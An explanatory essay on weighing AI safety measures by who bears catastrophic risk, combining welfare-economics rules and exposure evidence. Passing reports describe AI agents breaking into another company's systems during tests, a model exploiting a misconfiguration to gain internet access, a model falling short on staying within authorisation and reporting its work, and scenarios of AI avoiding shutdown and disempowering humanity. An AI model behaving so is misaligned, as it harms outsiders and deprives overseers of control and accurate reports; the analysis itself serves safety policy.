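# Ranking AI risk-reduction options when catastrophic risk falls unevenly

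## The decision and the terms needed to describe it

Advanced AI systems could cause deaths on a large scale, either through misuse, such as attacks on hospitals or power grids, or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Developers and governments can lower that risk by building safeguards into a model, withholding it from part of the public, or delaying its development. An obvious way to compare these measures is by how much each reduces the expected number of deaths. To calculate that number, the deaths in each possible outcome are multiplied by the outcome's probability, and the results are added together.

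The number of expected deaths an option prevents doesn't show whose deaths they are. One option may prevent a million expected deaths among people with long and comfortable lives, and another a million among people who are poorer, sicker or in far greater danger to begin with. These options are equal by a count of deaths. Anyone choosing between them needs either an argument that the difference is irrelevant or a criterion that takes it into account. Economists and philosophers have proposed several such criteria, mostly for taxes, medicine and safety regulation, and they do not always rank options the same way.

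### Decisions that move risk between people

An option is any policy or deployment choice that changes people's risk from AI. It may not look like a decision about how to distribute that risk. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI made three decisions that it presented as general safety matters, but each could have lowered risk more for some people than for others.

One concerned Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at that level with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced of these functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. It warned that the extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including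 defensive security work. Fortune (2026) described the aim as a balance between helping companies prevent attacks and not empowering attackers.

The restriction keeps a powerful tool from attackers, which helps everyone who depends on software and perhaps helps most where defences are weakest. It also determines who can repair their systems first. If the testers are mostly large firms in rich countries, their customers become safer early on, while a water utility elsewhere waits and faces attackers who have other models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports a related complaint from some security researchers about Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defenders. They say its limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the guardrails removed. According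 to the same article, OpenAI is also using computing power to find and patch flaws in open-source code for free. Those patches can protect people who will never have access to the model.

OpenAI also paused training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July during a test of their hacking skills. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. It held its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

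A pause of this kind lowers the risk to outsiders whose computers a model in training might reach, who may not be customers or even know that the model exists. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought great cost and delays to its research. Part of that burden falls on the people who would have benefited soonest from the next model, and they may be quite different from the people the pause protects. If a less careful developer uses the time to catch up, that developer could reintroduce some of the risk.

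The third decision was OpenAI's choice to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September. In Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in reporting its work to users. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, so in practice the decision was a delay. In the meantime, it mainly protected people who would have given the model tasks and anyone whose accounts or data it could have accessed on their behalf, and did little for anyone else.

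OpenAI's statements on Astra and on the pause classify the dangers by cause, either malicious users or a model acting without authorisation. They contain no estimate of which populations would be harmed or how far each population's risk fell. To compare how the options distribute risk, a decision-maker would need an exposure profile for each option, which is a table of every group's size, level of well-being and probability of death or other grave loss.

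### A fictional example

The profile below uses fictional figures, kept small and round so that the arithmetic is easy to follow. A real profile would have to be based on evidence about who faces the risk. Two groups, A and B, have 100 million people each. People in A have better lives than people in B and a lower risk of dying in an AI catastrophe this decade. A government can afford only one of two safeguards, which cost the same. Option 1 protects A and option 2 protects B.

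| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 million | 100 million |
| Lifetime well-being with survival | 80 | 40 |
| Lifetime well-being with death this decade | 40 | 20 |
| Risk of death with neither option | 1% | 3% |
| Risk of death under option 1 | 0% | 3% |
| Risk of death under option 2 | 1% | 2% |

With neither option, the expected number of deaths is 1 million in A and 3 million in B. Option 1 reduces expected deaths in A to zero, while Option 2 reduces those in B to 2 million. Both options lower the expected total from 4 million to 3 million, so comparing total expected deaths does not show which is better.

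In the example, B has both lower well-being and higher risk, but these disadvantages don't always occur together. A wealthy city that runs on networked machines might face more danger from a cyberattack than a poor village. A rule that favours people at high risk would then favour a different group than a rule that favours people with bad lives. The example also leaves out every loss short of death and treats all members of a group as alike.

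### Lifetime well-being, prospects and outcomes

Lifetime well-being measures how well a person's whole life goes, from birth to death, on a scale that allows comparison between people. A member of A who dies this decade is at 40 rather than zero because the good years already lived count. A member of B who survives is also at 40, so on this measure the two are equally well off, which may seem odd. If only well-being from today onwards counted, the victim in A would be at the bottom, because the dead have no future well-being. The choice between these measures is a moral one, and it affects who counts as badly off under a rule.

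The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no empirical test can show how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. If he was right, the 80 and the 40 in the table reflect a value judgement, not a measurement. Rules that add up or weight well-being require such a judgement.

When the decision is made, nobody knows who will die. A person's prospect is the set of outcomes that he or she may face, with their probabilities. With neither option in place, each member of A has a 99% chance of a life at 80 and a 1% chance of a life at 40, so their expected lifetime well-being is 0.99 × 80 + 0.01 × 40 = 79.6. For each member of B, it is 0.97 × 40 + 0.03 × 20 = 39.4. Judging ex ante means judging by these prospects, before anyone knows what will happen.

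Judging ex post means assessing each possible outcome as a whole, based on the lives people would end up with, and weighting each assessment by the outcome's probability. If the deaths strike people independently of one another, as road accidents mostly do, the outcome will almost certainly be close to 99 million people at 80, 98 million at 40 (the survivors in B and the dead in A), and 3 million at 20. The worst off ex ante are everyone in group B, at 39.4 each, while the worst off ex post are the 3 million who die in B, at 20 each, who cannot be identified in advance.

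The same prospects also fit a world in which there is a 97% chance that everyone in B survives and a 3% chance that all 100 million die. Each person's prospect and the expected number of deaths are the same as before, but the possible outcomes are completely different. A simple exposure profile like the one in the table does not show which of these worlds it describes, and an ex post judgement may depend on which it is.

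### Adding up, priority and equality

A social welfare function is a formula that turns everyone's well-being into one number for ranking options. The economist Abram Bergson introduced the term in 1938, with the aim of making the value judgements in welfare economics explicit. Leaving risk aside for the moment, the simplest such function is the plain sum:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

where u₁ is the first person's lifetime well-being, u₂ the second's, and so on. This gives the utilitarian rule, which under risk becomes the sum of expected well-being. A gain of one unit adds one to the total, whoever receives it. The rule is impartial between people, and for that reason it is indifferent to how well-being is spread among them.

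Prioritarians agree that well-being is what matters and that one should add across people, but they hold that a gain has more moral value the worse off its recipient is. The weight given to a gain depends only on the recipient's own level of well-being. For a prioritarian, raising someone from 40 to 41 has the same value whether the neighbours are at 80 or at 45.

Strict egalitarians think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. If everyone in A fell from 80 to 40 and nobody in B gained anything, an egalitarian could say that this was better in one respect, because the gap had closed, while still judging it worse overall. A prioritarian would find nothing good in it, because no badly off person would be better off. Philosophers call this case levelling down, and it leads many people drawn to equality to favour prioritarianism instead.

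Both views differ from maximin, which judges a distribution only by its worst-off member. Under maximin, the smallest gain to that person outweighs any loss to everyone else, as long as no one ends up worse off than that person. A prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits to the worst off, but large enough benefits to others can still outweigh them.

Prioritarians believe that when two people gain equally in well-being, the gain to the worse-off person counts for more. This is easy to confuse with the more familiar claim that a thousand dollars usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one, since the poor person may need it for medicine and the rich person may not notice it. Utilitarians accept that claim, which is about the size of the benefit, and many of their arguments for redistribution rest on it. Prioritarians give the worse-off person's gain extra weight after the benefit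 has been measured in well-being.

The difference matters for deaths. In the fictional example, a member of A who dies loses 40 units of lifetime well-being and a member of B loses 20, because the people in A had better lives to lose. The size of the loss therefore favours protecting A, while priority for the worse off favours protecting B. A rule that mixes the two without separating them will hide this conflict.

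### The weighting formula

Prioritarians put the extra weight into the sum by passing each person's well-being through a function g before adding:

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

The form of this expression is less arbitrary than it may look. With three or more people, any ranking of distributions that has four properties can be written as a sum of this form, in which g rises with well-being. First, a distribution ranks higher if someone gains and nobody loses. Second, the ranking does not depend on who holds which position. Third, it does not jump when well-being changes by a tiny amount. Fourth, the comparison of two distributions does not depend on anyone whose well-being is the same in both. The egalitarian objects to the fourth property, because others can still be worse off than the people whose well-being stays the same.

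A fifth condition, which economists call the Pigou–Dalton principle, is that transferring well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one should be an improvement if the total stays the same and the two don't merely trade places. The utilitarian rule satisfies only a weak version of this, on which the transfer does no harm. For the transfer to be a strict improvement, g must curve so that each further unit of well-being adds less than the one before.

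Many functions flatten. If the ranking should also stay the same when one multiplies everybody's well-being by the same positive number, as when a scale from 0 to 100 becomes a scale from 0 to 1,000, only one family remains (up to a constant and a change of units):

g(u) = u^(1−γ) / (1−γ), and g(u) = ln u when γ = 1

Here γ (gamma) is the degree of inequality aversion, which has to be chosen separately, and ln is the natural logarithm. At γ = 0 the formula reduces to g(u) = u, which is the utilitarian rule. A larger γ makes the weight fall faster as well-being rises, and as γ grows without limit, the ranking approaches one that always puts the worst-off person first.

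Suppose a person at 40 and a person at 80 each gain one unit of well-being. With γ = 1, the first person's gain adds ln 41 − ln 40 ≈ 0.0247 to the total, about twice the ln 81 − ln 80 ≈ 0.0124 that the second person's gain adds. With γ = 2, the first gain adds about four times as much as the second, and with γ = 0 they add the same amount. In general, a very small gain to a person with well-being u has a weight of u^(−γ), so a person with half the well-being gets 2^γ times the weight.

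The same two people show how the formula separates the effect of money from the effect of priority. Suppose a thousand dollars adds 4 units of well-being for the person at 40 and only 1 unit for the person at 80. A utilitarian then counts the first gift as four times as valuable. With γ = 1, the ratio becomes (ln 44 − ln 40) / (ln 81 − ln 80), or nearly eight. The factor of four comes from how much well-being the money adds for each person, and the remaining factor of nearly two comes from the moral weight given to the worse-off person. An analyst who applied a curved function directly to income would get a single number and could not tell how much of it came from each effect.

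The formula requires everyone's well-being to be above zero, since ln 0 is undefined. The zero point must also be meaningful, because moving it changes the relative weights. Adding 20 units to both people, which puts them at 60 and 100, lowers the worse-off person's weight at γ = 1 from twice the other's to about 1.7 times, although the gap between them is the same. When γ is above 1, the values of g are negative. This is harmless as long as every option involves the same number of people, because only the differences matter then.

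Under risk, one must also choose whether to apply g before or after averaging over possible outcomes. Applying g to each person's expected well-being evaluates people by their prospects. The alternative is to apply g to each person's well-being in every possible outcome, add up the results within each outcome, and then average the totals. The order makes no difference for the utilitarian rule, but it does when g is curved, so two prioritarians with the same γ and the same exposure profile can disagree about which option is better.

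## Who is exposed to AI catastrophe

An analyst filling in an exposure profile can take each group's size from a census and estimate its well-being at least roughly from data on income, health and life expectancy. The probability of death is much harder to estimate, because there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from.

Splitting that probability into parts makes it easier to see what evidence would help. Jones (2023), in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, a chapter on justice and global catastrophic risk, draws on a division of risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For one kind of catastrophe, the division gives:

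risk of death = P(event) × P(it reaches the person, if it happens) × P(death, if it reaches the person)

In the fictional example, if an event with a 5% probability reached everyone and killed a fifth of A and three fifths of B, A's risk would be 1% and B's would be 3%. The event is equally probable for both groups, so the whole difference in risk comes from the other two factors.

Safeguards differ in which factor they change. A safeguard that halves the probability of the event cuts A's risk from 1% to 0.5% and B's from 3% to 1.5%, so it prevents three times as many expected deaths in B as in A, although nobody designed it to favour B. Vaccines, backup generators and early access to security tools change the other two factors, mainly for the people who get them.

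### Six ways a catastrophe could reach people

An AI-assisted biological attack would begin with advice that the attacker could not easily get elsewhere. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes future systems that could guide an untrained person through designing, building and testing a pathogen. The attacker might make the pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment.

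If an engineered pathogen spreads from person to person, distance from the attack protects people only for a while. After that, survival depends on factors such as crowded housing, oxygen supply and how soon a vaccine arrives. Rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines, and a repeat would leave poorer countries unprotected for longer. Age may raise the risk in rich countries, because their populations are older and COVID-19 was far deadlier for old people. But the influenza of 1918 killed unusually many young adults, and nobody knows which pattern an engineered pathogen would follow. An analyst could therefore defend assigning a higher risk to people without hospitals, but not a particular difference by age.

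A cyberattack on infrastructure kills indirectly, when hospitals, water treatment or heating stop working. Rich places depend more on networked machines, but they have more money for generators, spare parts and security staff. A village without a grid connection loses little when the grid fails. A large city with a fragile grid and few backups may be worse off than either a rich place or an unconnected village. These dependencies can change within a few years. Abungu and colleagues note that less than 1% of Myanmar's population had internet access in 2011 and roughly 44% had it by 2020, so an old exposure profile could be badly wrong about cyberattacks.

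Africa, Asia and the Middle East have had the most conflicts involving states over the past 40 years, and Africa alone had around 31 in 2020. Abungu and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons would make such conflicts deadlier and easier to start, because leaders would risk fewer of their own soldiers. They consider the objection that armed groups in poor countries lack the skills and computing power to use these weapons. They reply that foreign governments, smugglers and commercial drone makers could supply these groups, and that prices will fall.

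That answer is fairly convincing for drones, which have already spread in this way, but less so for a system that runs in a data centre abroad, because its owner can switch it off. The record also supports only part of the conclusion. If AI makes existing wars deadlier, people living near them face the greatest danger, but past conflicts in poor countries are weak evidence about the chance of a war between major powers. Such a war could kill more people than all the other wars combined, and many of its targets would be rich cities.

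Repression also belongs in an exposure profile, mostly as a grave loss other than death. Abungu and colleagues expect it to be worse in countries with weak courts, poorly funded civil society groups and no effective data protection law. They also note that about 25 of 45 African countries came under one-party or military rule between 1960 and 1980. Weak institutions make it easier for a government to spy on its critics, but they may also make it harder to run a surveillance system over a whole population, unless the government can buy one ready-made. China, one of the paper's examples of AI surveillance, is not a weak state.

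Many poorer countries have built their exports on cheap labour, and their economies could collapse if automation undercuts it. Companies that moved telephone sales or IT support abroad might bring the work home and automate it, and they might later do the same with manufacturing if robots become capable enough. This mechanism, which Abungu and colleagues take from economic research, is plausible. However, the office work that AI seems likely to replace first makes up a larger share of jobs in rich countries, so the early losses could be heavier there, even if those countries can better afford to support the unemployed.

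Much of this argument is also about a growing gap between countries. If incomes rise by 1% in a poor country and 10% in a rich one, the gap grows although nobody has become poorer. An egalitarian may regret that, but a prioritarian would count no loss. In an actual collapse, savings, unemployment insurance and the government's ability to borrow would determine who went hungry.

Loss of control over AI can expose everyone nearly equally. Abungu and colleagues describe systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, avoid shutdown, acquire resources and eventually disempower humanity or alter the environment to suit their own computing. If extinction followed, the last two factors in the formula would equal 1 for everyone, and neither wealth nor distance would protect anyone. A risk of extinction therefore shrinks the relative difference in risk between groups. Adding a separate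 2% risk of extinction to the fictional example would raise A's risk from 1% to about 3% and B's from 3% to about 5%, so B's risk would be less than twice A's.

If people lost control of an AI system but humanity survived, the harm could be as uneven as in a war, but its distribution would depend on the system's goals. Abungu and colleagues argue that mass deaths in poorer countries would be particularly unjust if the technology that caused them was built in richer countries and mainly benefited those richer countries. This may give people in poorer countries a stronger claim to protection, but it is not evidence that they face a higher risk of death.

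### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of experts on how severe various AI risks are and who is most vulnerable to them. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 types of risk, but experts gave detailed ratings only for those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

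To estimate the harm from each risk over the following five years, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The experts did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the mean probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks.

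| Risk, from Saeri and colleagues | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10%. With mitigation, five stayed above that level: dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None fell below 5%.

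Copying these percentages into an exposure profile as risks of death would be a mistake, because "catastrophic" in the survey could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would reach the financial threshold even if society were flourishing. Others thought that AI-assisted scams and cyberattacks already cost enough to qualify.

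Saeri and colleagues contrast their results with forecasting tournaments that used stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, and produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. A single forecaster's probability of a million deaths should fall between the two sets of estimates, which leaves a very wide range. Differences between the participants may also explain part of the gap. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried.

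The figures for different risks can't be added into a total, because one attack can count towards several risks. The comparison between scenarios is also rough, because mitigation was described in only one sentence and two experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

The panel also rated the vulnerability and responsibility of seven types of actor from 1 to 5. AI users and "affected stakeholders", people or organisations that AI affects indirectly, had median vulnerability scores of 4 to 5 for nearly all risks. Developers typically scored 3 to 4, and suppliers of computing power, cloud services or data mostly scored 2. The order was almost the reverse for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose models scored 4 to 5, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies, while affected stakeholders scored 2 to 3 on most risks.

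In other industries, too, the people most exposed to harm are often not the ones responsible for preventing it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, compares AI to aviation and medicine, where the public is most vulnerable and manufacturers and regulators are responsible for safety. Mandatory standards and liability give those responsible a reason to act. The summary describes such mechanisms for AI as new or absent, so a developer that slows down for safety bears the cost while most of the benefit goes to others.

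These categories are too broad to profile people. A banker in Zurich and a farmer in Malawi can both be affected stakeholders. One of the two components in the survey's definition of vulnerability is how much an actor interacts with or depends on AI systems. A farmer who has never used AI would score low on that component but could still die from a pathogen designed with its help. The scores are also only an ordering, so a 4 does not mean twice the risk of a 2.

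Of 14 economic sectors, the experts rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. Sectors that use less AI, such as agriculture and manufacturing, had median scores of 2 to 3. These ratings concern organisations, and people rely on many sectors they don't work in. One panellist objected that the low-rated category of accommodation, food and other services also includes civil society organisations. The panellist cited a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross, which compromised the data of more than 515,000 people, including missing persons and families separated by conflict.

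The experts did not rate countries or income groups, and only a few mentioned them in written comments. One panellist called the global south "incredibly vulnerable" to the concentration of AI resources in the north. Another expected countries with limited digital infrastructure to suffer disproportionately from systems that work better for some groups than for others. Of the 211 panellists who gave their region, only two were from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean.

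### Whether poorer countries are more exposed

Jones argues that global catastrophic risk as a whole is higher in poorer countries, because a catastrophe does more damage where institutions are weak and money is short. Her main example is climate change. Between 1990 and 2015, the richest 10% of people caused 52% of carbon emissions and the poorest half caused 7%, yet the countries most vulnerable to climate change are mostly poor.

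Part of that pattern comes from geography, because warming has slowed growth in hot countries and increased it in cool ones. There is no reason to think AI would have the same effect. The comparison with climate change works better for people's ability to cope. During the California wildfires of 2018 to 2020, private firefighters protected the homes of very wealthy people. In Britain, coastal flooding is a greater danger to deprived communities, partly because many are in former industrial ports and declining resorts. Similar differences would probably affect who survives a pandemic or a long power cut. These differences also exist within countries, so a national average can obscure the much greater danger some people face.

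Jones also describes climate measures that harmed poor people. Hydroelectric reservoirs displaced already marginalised communities, and using crops for ethanol raised food prices. The limits on access to Astra could also harm poor people if defenders in poorer countries have to wait longest.

Abungu and colleagues also suggest that people in poorer countries may be easier for AI to manipulate. They cite surveys that found greater trust in AI in Brazil, China, India and South Africa than in richer countries, although their definition of the Global South excludes China. They also cite a 2020 literacy rate of 66% in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 89% globally, and research that links less education to belief in scientific misinformation. Trust and poor schooling might well make manipulation easier, but the trust surveys measured attitudes and did not test whether anyone was easier to deceive.

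Country-level figures on AI use are a poor substitute for figures on risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, warns that risks may differ between countries because of differences in adoption, infrastructure and institutions. According to BISI's briefing on that assessment, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than half the population uses AI in some countries, compared with less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

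Low adoption protects people from harms that come from using AI, such as an assistant that exceeds its instructions. It doesn't protect them from an epidemic or someone else's attack, and it may mean that fewer people know how to use AI for defence. Adoption is therefore a roughly accurate measure of exposure to the first kind of harm, but using it for the second could make more exposed people look safer.

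Evidence on resilience is less specific. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* relays the report's conclusion that technical safeguards need support from better detection tools and stronger institutions. UN India's *AI explained* makes a similar point, that countries need infrastructure, education, technical expertise and institutions. This advice is useful for deciding what to build, but calculating a risk of death from it would also require knowing how many lives each measure saves in a given catastrophe.

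The United Nations (2026) published the preliminary report of its scientific panel on AI in July, with a warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the technology's capabilities. That warning is relevant to the probability that a catastrophe happens, which is the part of the formula that is the same for everyone.

### Who gains from AI

A group that faces a high risk from AI might still be better off with it if the benefits are large enough. But countries that face a high risk may also receive a small share of the benefits. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* reports the UN panel's view that countries will not share the benefits fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills and international cooperation. According to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026), two countries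 hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading systems. Computing power is not a direct measure of benefit, since a clinic in Kenya can use a model that runs in Virginia. But the owners of the computing power collect much of the revenue and can decide who has access.

The fictional example can show how risks and benefits combine. Suppose that without AI everyone in A would have a lifetime well-being of 80 and everyone in B 40. AI brings the risks of death in the original table, 1% for A and 3% for B, but adds 2 units to the life of each survivor in A and 0.3 units to the life of each survivor in B. Expected well-being then changes as follows:

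A: 0.99 × 82 + 0.01 × 40 − 80 = +1.58

B: 0.97 × 40.3 + 0.03 × 20 − 40 ≈ −0.31

AI improves the prospects of everyone in A and worsens those of everyone in B. The sum for the two groups is positive, so a utilitarian would count AI as a gain. B would break even if each survivor received about 0.62 units, roughly twice what the group gets in this example. Sharing the benefits more widely could therefore make up for the risk without changing anyone's probability of death. People's ages and illnesses would also affect how much each group could gain from AI that arrives early.

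Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that current development could exclude billions of people from meaningful access to AI's benefits, especially in what they call the Global Majority countries. They propose a framework that combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, also included benefit-sharing among the priorities it presented for the UN panel.

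These proposals reflect expectations about what will happen without intervention, not measurements of what each country has gained so far. The framework's aims also conflict somewhat, because a model that can help a hospital develop treatments may also help an attacker develop a pathogen. Withholding the model could lower both a poor country's risk and its benefits. Redistributing money avoids that problem but does not give the country the ability to defend itself.

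### How much of the table evidence can fill

For some pathways, the evidence indicates which groups are more exposed. Good hospitals and early vaccines reduce deaths in a pandemic, and people near existing wars are most at risk from deadlier weapons. It is unclear whether richer or poorer groups are more exposed to cyberattacks and economic collapse, because richer groups tend to depend more on the systems at risk but also to be better protected. Extinction would kill everyone, but for every other pathway the size of the differences between groups is guesswork. Neither Saeri and colleagues nor Abungu and colleagues estimate a probability of death by country or income group.

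An analyst could enter ranges instead of single figures. Suppose that A's risk is 1% and the evidence shows only that B's is between 0.5% and 3%. A rule that favours people with worse lives would still favour B, since B's well-being is far below A's throughout that range. A rule that favours people at higher risk would favour A at the bottom of the range and B at the top, so its result depends on B's actual risk, which the evidence doesn't settle.

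## Rules without distributional weights: deaths, total well-being and willingness to pay

An analyst who has filled in an exposure profile still needs a rule for ranking the options. Three common rules give no extra weight to people who are badly off. They rank options by expected deaths, total well-being or what people would pay to be safer, and can produce different rankings from the same profile.

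### Counting deaths and adding up well-being

The count of expected deaths needs only the number of people in each group, n, and their risk of death, r:

D = n_A × r_A + n_B × r_B

The option with the lowest D ranks first, so the two options in the fictional example tie. They would still tie if everyone in A were 20 years old and everyone in B were 90.

Ranking options by expected deaths has some appeal. It requires no comparison of one person's well-being with another's, so Robbins's objection doesn't apply, and nobody's death counts for less because of poverty or illness. But only deaths affect the ranking. If delaying a model prevented one expected death and kept a cure for blindness from a million people for a year, the delay would rank higher than releasing the model on time.

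The utilitarian rule also needs each group's lifetime well-being with survival, u, and with death, v. A group contributes

n × [(1 − r) × u + r × v]

to the total, and the option with the highest total ranks first. Since A and B are the same size, it is enough to add one average member of each:

Option 1: 80 + 39.4 = 119.4

Option 2: 79.6 + 39.6 = 119.2

With neither option the sum is 119.0, so option 1 achieves twice the gain of option 2.

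The rule favours A because its members lose 40 units by dying and B's members lose only 20, but a richer group does not always have more to lose. If the people in A were old and each lost only 15 units by dying, the rule would favour option 2. The result is the same whether the analyst counts whole lives or only future years, because leaving out the past lowers u and v by the same amount and so does not change the loss from dying.

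The result is uncomfortable when people have less to lose because of poverty, discrimination or disability, since the worse their lives are, the less their deaths count under the rule. Utilitarians can answer that a larger loss is worse, whoever suffers it. They can also appeal to a thought experiment used by the economist John Harsanyi. Someone who had an equal chance of being in either group and wanted the highest expected well-being would choose option 1. Critics reply that a gamble taken by one person is a poor model for a choice in which some people gain and others lose.

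### The value of a statistical life

Cost-benefit analysis values benefits at what people would pay for them. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. It describes the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk, not the price at which anyone would sell their life.

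Hammitt and Treich (2021), in *Fatality Risk Regulation*, derive it from a person's expected well-being over a single period:

U = p × u(c) + (1 − p) × v(c)

Here p is the probability of surviving, c is the person's wealth, u(c) is well-being with survival, and v(c) is well-being with death, which can include the satisfaction of leaving money to one's children. If p rises by a small amount dp, the most the person would pay is the sum that leaves U unchanged:

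[u(c) − v(c)] × dp + [p × u′(c) + (1 − p) × v′(c)] × dc = 0

The terms u′(c) and v′(c) stand for the well-being that one more dollar adds in life and as a bequest. Rearranging gives the value of a statistical life, or VSL:

VSL = −dc/dp = [u(c) − v(c)] / [p × u′(c) + (1 − p) × v′(c)]

The numerator of the fraction is what the person loses by dying, as in the utilitarian rule. The denominator is the expected well-being the person gives up with each dollar spent on safety.

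The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the well-being a person would lose by dying, divided by the well-being they would expect to gain from an extra dollar. Greater wealth increases the loss from dying, on the usual assumption that a dollar is worth more to the living than as a bequest. It also reduces the gain from an extra dollar, so the VSL rises faster with wealth than the loss from dying does.

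A higher risk of death leaves the numerator unchanged but puts more weight on v′(c), the smaller of the two terms in the denominator, so the fraction rises. People who will probably die have less use for their money and would give up more of it for a given improvement in their chances of survival. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect.

To apply the formula to the fictional example, suppose that members of A have $400,000 each and members of B $100,000, that the well-being still ahead of a survivor is proportional to the square root of wealth, and that nobody cares about bequests. These assumptions fit the original table, since four times the wealth gives twice the remaining well-being, 40 units against 20. The formula then simplifies to VSL = 2c/p:

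A: 2 × $400,000 / 0.99 ≈ $808,000

B: 2 × $100,000 / 0.97 ≈ $206,000

Each member of A would pay about $8,000 to lower the risk by one percentage point, and each member of B about $2,000. Total willingness to pay is roughly $800 billion for option 1 and $200 billion for option 2. B's higher risk raises its value of a statistical life by only about 2%, so wealth accounts for almost all of the difference.

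The utilitarian rule favours option 1 by two to one, and willingness to pay favours it by about four to one. The extra factor of two comes from measuring well-being in dollars. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, point out that for small changes, cost-benefit analysis gives the same result as a utilitarian sum that gives more weight to people who would benefit less from an extra dollar. Economists call cost-benefit analysis "unweighted" because it counts every dollar equally, but it gives more weight to the well-being of the rich. Some governments counteract this with income weights.

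Hammitt and Treich report a simulation of the United States that shows how large the effect could be. It divides the population into fifths by income, gives poorer people a higher death rate, and makes each year's well-being depend on the logarithm of income. At age 40, the VSL in the richest fifth was about 30 times that in the poorest. Under the utilitarian rule, reducing risk for the richest fifth was worth only 2.5 to 3 times as much as the same reduction for the poorest. With logarithmic well-being, the VSL ratio is roughly the utilitarian ratio multiplied by the income ratio, which was about 8 to 13 at most ages. A different assumption about how income affects well-being would change these figures, but the VSL will be more sensitive to wealth than the utilitarian value as long as an extra dollar adds less to the well-being of the rich.

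### Five properties of the rules

Adler and colleagues compare cost-benefit analysis with utilitarian and prioritarian rules by the social value each assigns to a small increase in one person's chance of survival. Cost-benefit analysis assigns the VSL, and the utilitarian rule assigns u − v. Ex ante prioritarianism applies the weighting function g to expected well-being, U, and assigns g′(U) × (u − v). The weight g′(U) is larger for people with poor prospects. Ex post prioritarianism applies g to the possible outcomes and assigns g(u) − g(v).

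Transformed rules apply a further function, h, to the total for each outcome before averaging over the outcomes, so the result can depend on whether deaths occur together.

Two of the five properties concern differences between people. A rule is sensitive to wealth if it always gives more value to protecting the richer of two people with the same risk. It is sensitive to baseline risk if it gives more value to protecting whichever of two equally wealthy people is in greater danger. A rule with either property can't have the third, equal value of risk reduction, which requires the same value for everyone.

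A preference for risk equity means that it is better to shift risk from a person in greater danger to one in less danger, provided that their risks move closer together and the total stays the same. For example, it is better for two people to face risks of 2% each than 1% and 3%. Adler and colleagues call the preference weak if it holds only between people of equal wealth, and strong if it always holds.

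Catastrophe aversion concerns how many people die at once. A catastrophe-averse rule ranks the certain death of 3 million people in B as better than a 3% chance that all 100 million die, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

| Rule | Sensitive to wealth | Sensitive to baseline risk | Equal value of risk reduction | Risk equity | Catastrophe aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Yes | Yes | No | Weak, and only for changes from the status quo | No |
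| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No, unless death costs everyone the same | No | No |
| Ex ante prioritarian | Depends on g, u and v | Yes | No | Weak; strong if g is logarithmic and bequests count for nothing | No |
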